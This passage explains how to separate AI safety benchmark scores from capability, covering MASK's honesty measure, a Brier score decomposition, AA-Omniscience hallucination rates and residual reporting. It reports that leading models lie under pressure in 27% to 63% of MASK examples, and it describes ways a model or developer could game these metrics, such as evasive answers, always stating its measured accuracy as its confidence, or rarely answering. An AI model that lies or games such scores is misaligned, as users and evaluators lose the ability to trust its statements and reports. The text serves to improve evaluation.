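Researchers can evaluate a safety method without a baseline by comparing a model with itself, as in the study of emergent misalignment. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this in *The MASK Benchmark* with two methods for making models lie less. One added an instruction to be honest. The other trained small additions to the model that moved its internal activity towards the patterns it shows when told to be honest.

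| Method | Gain in honesty, Llama-2-7B | Gain in honesty, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest | +12.2 points | +8.8 points |
| Changed internal activity | +6.6 points | +13.1 points |

The instruction worked better in the smaller model and the training worked better in the larger one, so a result from one model may not hold for another. This comparison also estimates only a method's total effect. Testing capability both times would show whether it changed, but not how much of the gain in honesty came from that change.

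Holding the model fixed also depends on researchers following a rule, and *Safetywashing* warns that such rules have historically been weak. Early research on whether image classifiers could cope with corrupted pictures proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved to tests more closely correlated with it. Similarly, the BBQ bias test included clear questions only as a contrast to its ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear ones as a safety measure.

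Ren and colleagues expect strong pressure to break the rules whenever making models more capable can raise a popular safety score, so they prefer tests that control for capability by design.

### Separating calibration from accuracy

Their main example is calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so it gets 70% of answers right when it is 70% confident. A common way to measure this is the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, it is the average of $(c - Y)^2$, where $c$ is the model's confidence in its answer and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

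To see what the score combines, take all the answers with the same confidence $c$, and let $a$ be the share of them that are right. Write $c - Y$ as $(c - a) + (a - Y)$ and square it:

$$(c - Y)^2 = (c - a)^2 + 2(c - a)(a - Y) + (a - Y)^2$$

Since the average of $Y$ in this group is $a$, the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to $a(1 - a)$, the variance of a result that is 1 with probability $a$. Averaging over all levels of confidence gives

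$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{E\left[(c - a)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\left[a(1 - a)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The refinement term is small when the model is nearly always right, so an accurate model can get a good Brier score even if it is badly calibrated. Three invented models show this.

| Model's behaviour | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
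|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% confident, right 60% of the time | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% confident on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and right that often | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Always 100% confident, right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last model has the best Brier score and is the only one that is overconfident.

Ren and colleagues used a fuller version of the Brier score, which includes the model's probabilities for every possible answer. Across chat models, this score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, while root mean squared calibration error, which is the square root of the calibration term, correlated at only 0.20. For image classifiers, the correlations were 0.985 and 0.15. Chat models also had calibration errors 11.5% higher on average than base models.

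The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy then stays much the same. For comparing different models, Ren and colleagues recommend calibration error. But calibration error doesn't measure whether a model's confidence helps users tell which answers to trust. The first two models in the table both have a calibration error of zero, yet only the second model's confidence helps with this. A developer could get a perfect score by measuring how often its model is right and having it always state that number as its confidence.

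### Separating honesty from accuracy

MASK does something similar for honesty. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The testers give the model a reason to state something false and record its answer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. The testers also ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what the model believes.

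A lie is a statement that contradicts the model's own belief. Suppose the correct figure is 11.4%. A model that says 15% both under pressure and when asked neutrally is wrong but honest. If it answers 11.4% when asked neutrally but writes "below 5%" in a press release, its belief is accurate and the press release is a lie.

Separating honesty from accuracy made a large difference. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The scores come from an automated judge, which agreed with human labels on 86% of 150 sampled examples.

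Capability can still affect the honesty score. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, MASK treats it as having no belief and doesn't count a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often, which gives them more opportunities to lie. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50% of the examples and a large one in 90%, and each lies in 40% of those cases. Their scores for avoiding lies would be 80% and 64%. This could explain part of the score's negative correlation with compute.

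MASK also counts an evasive answer as not lying. None of the leading models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so a good score may mean that a model often avoided the question.

### Counting only the questions a model can't answer

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measure how often models guess when they don't know. They ask 6,000 difficult factual questions and tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions it gets right:

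$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{partly right} + \text{wrong} + \text{not attempted}}$$

GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Grok 4 had 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was just 26%. These differences in hallucination rate would be hard to see in a test that counted only correct answers.

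But the questions that remain differ between models, so a model can look worse after it learns something. A model that gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 60 has a hallucination rate of 25%, because it answered 20 of the 80 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 40 of the questions it had declined, it still gives the same 20 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 20 out of 40, or 50%. An analyst could compare two models more fairly by using only the questions that neither answered correctly.

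A model can also get a very low hallucination rate by hardly ever answering. On one version of the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

Jackson and colleagues also publish the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It discourages guessing, but it makes accuracy part of the score again. In the example, the index rises from 0 to 40 while the hallucination rate doubles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the index mainly because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the original study.

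Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists AA-Omniscience as part of the company's general Intelligence Index. An analyst who used that index to adjust these results for capability would have the same test on both sides of the regression.

### Publishing the parts of the score

Anyone who publishes a residual can make it much easier to interpret by including the numbers behind it. The next table gives these numbers for Cedar, before and after each of the two changes that raised its residual. The intervals assume that both tests have a reliability of 0.9 and that the fitted line is exact.

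| Cedar | Safety | Capability | Expected safety | Residual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 60 | 70 | 0 | −12 to +12 |
| Safer model | 75 | 60 | 70 | +5 | −7 to +17 |
| Weaker results on capability tests | 70 | 50 | 65 | +5 | −7 to +17 |

A list of residuals alone would show the same improvement in the last two rows. The other columns show that the safety score rose in only one of them, and the intervals show that even this gain could easily be noise. A buyer can use the raw safety score, and a regulator can see how capable the model is.

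The table should also state which models the line was fitted to and when, who ran the capability tests and under what settings, and whether any filters were active. A reader could then recalculate the residual with a different baseline. A company could still quote only the residual in an advertisement, and later papers could drop the other columns, as happened with the early robustness metrics. A regulator or leaderboard that accepted only complete results would make these omissions harder.
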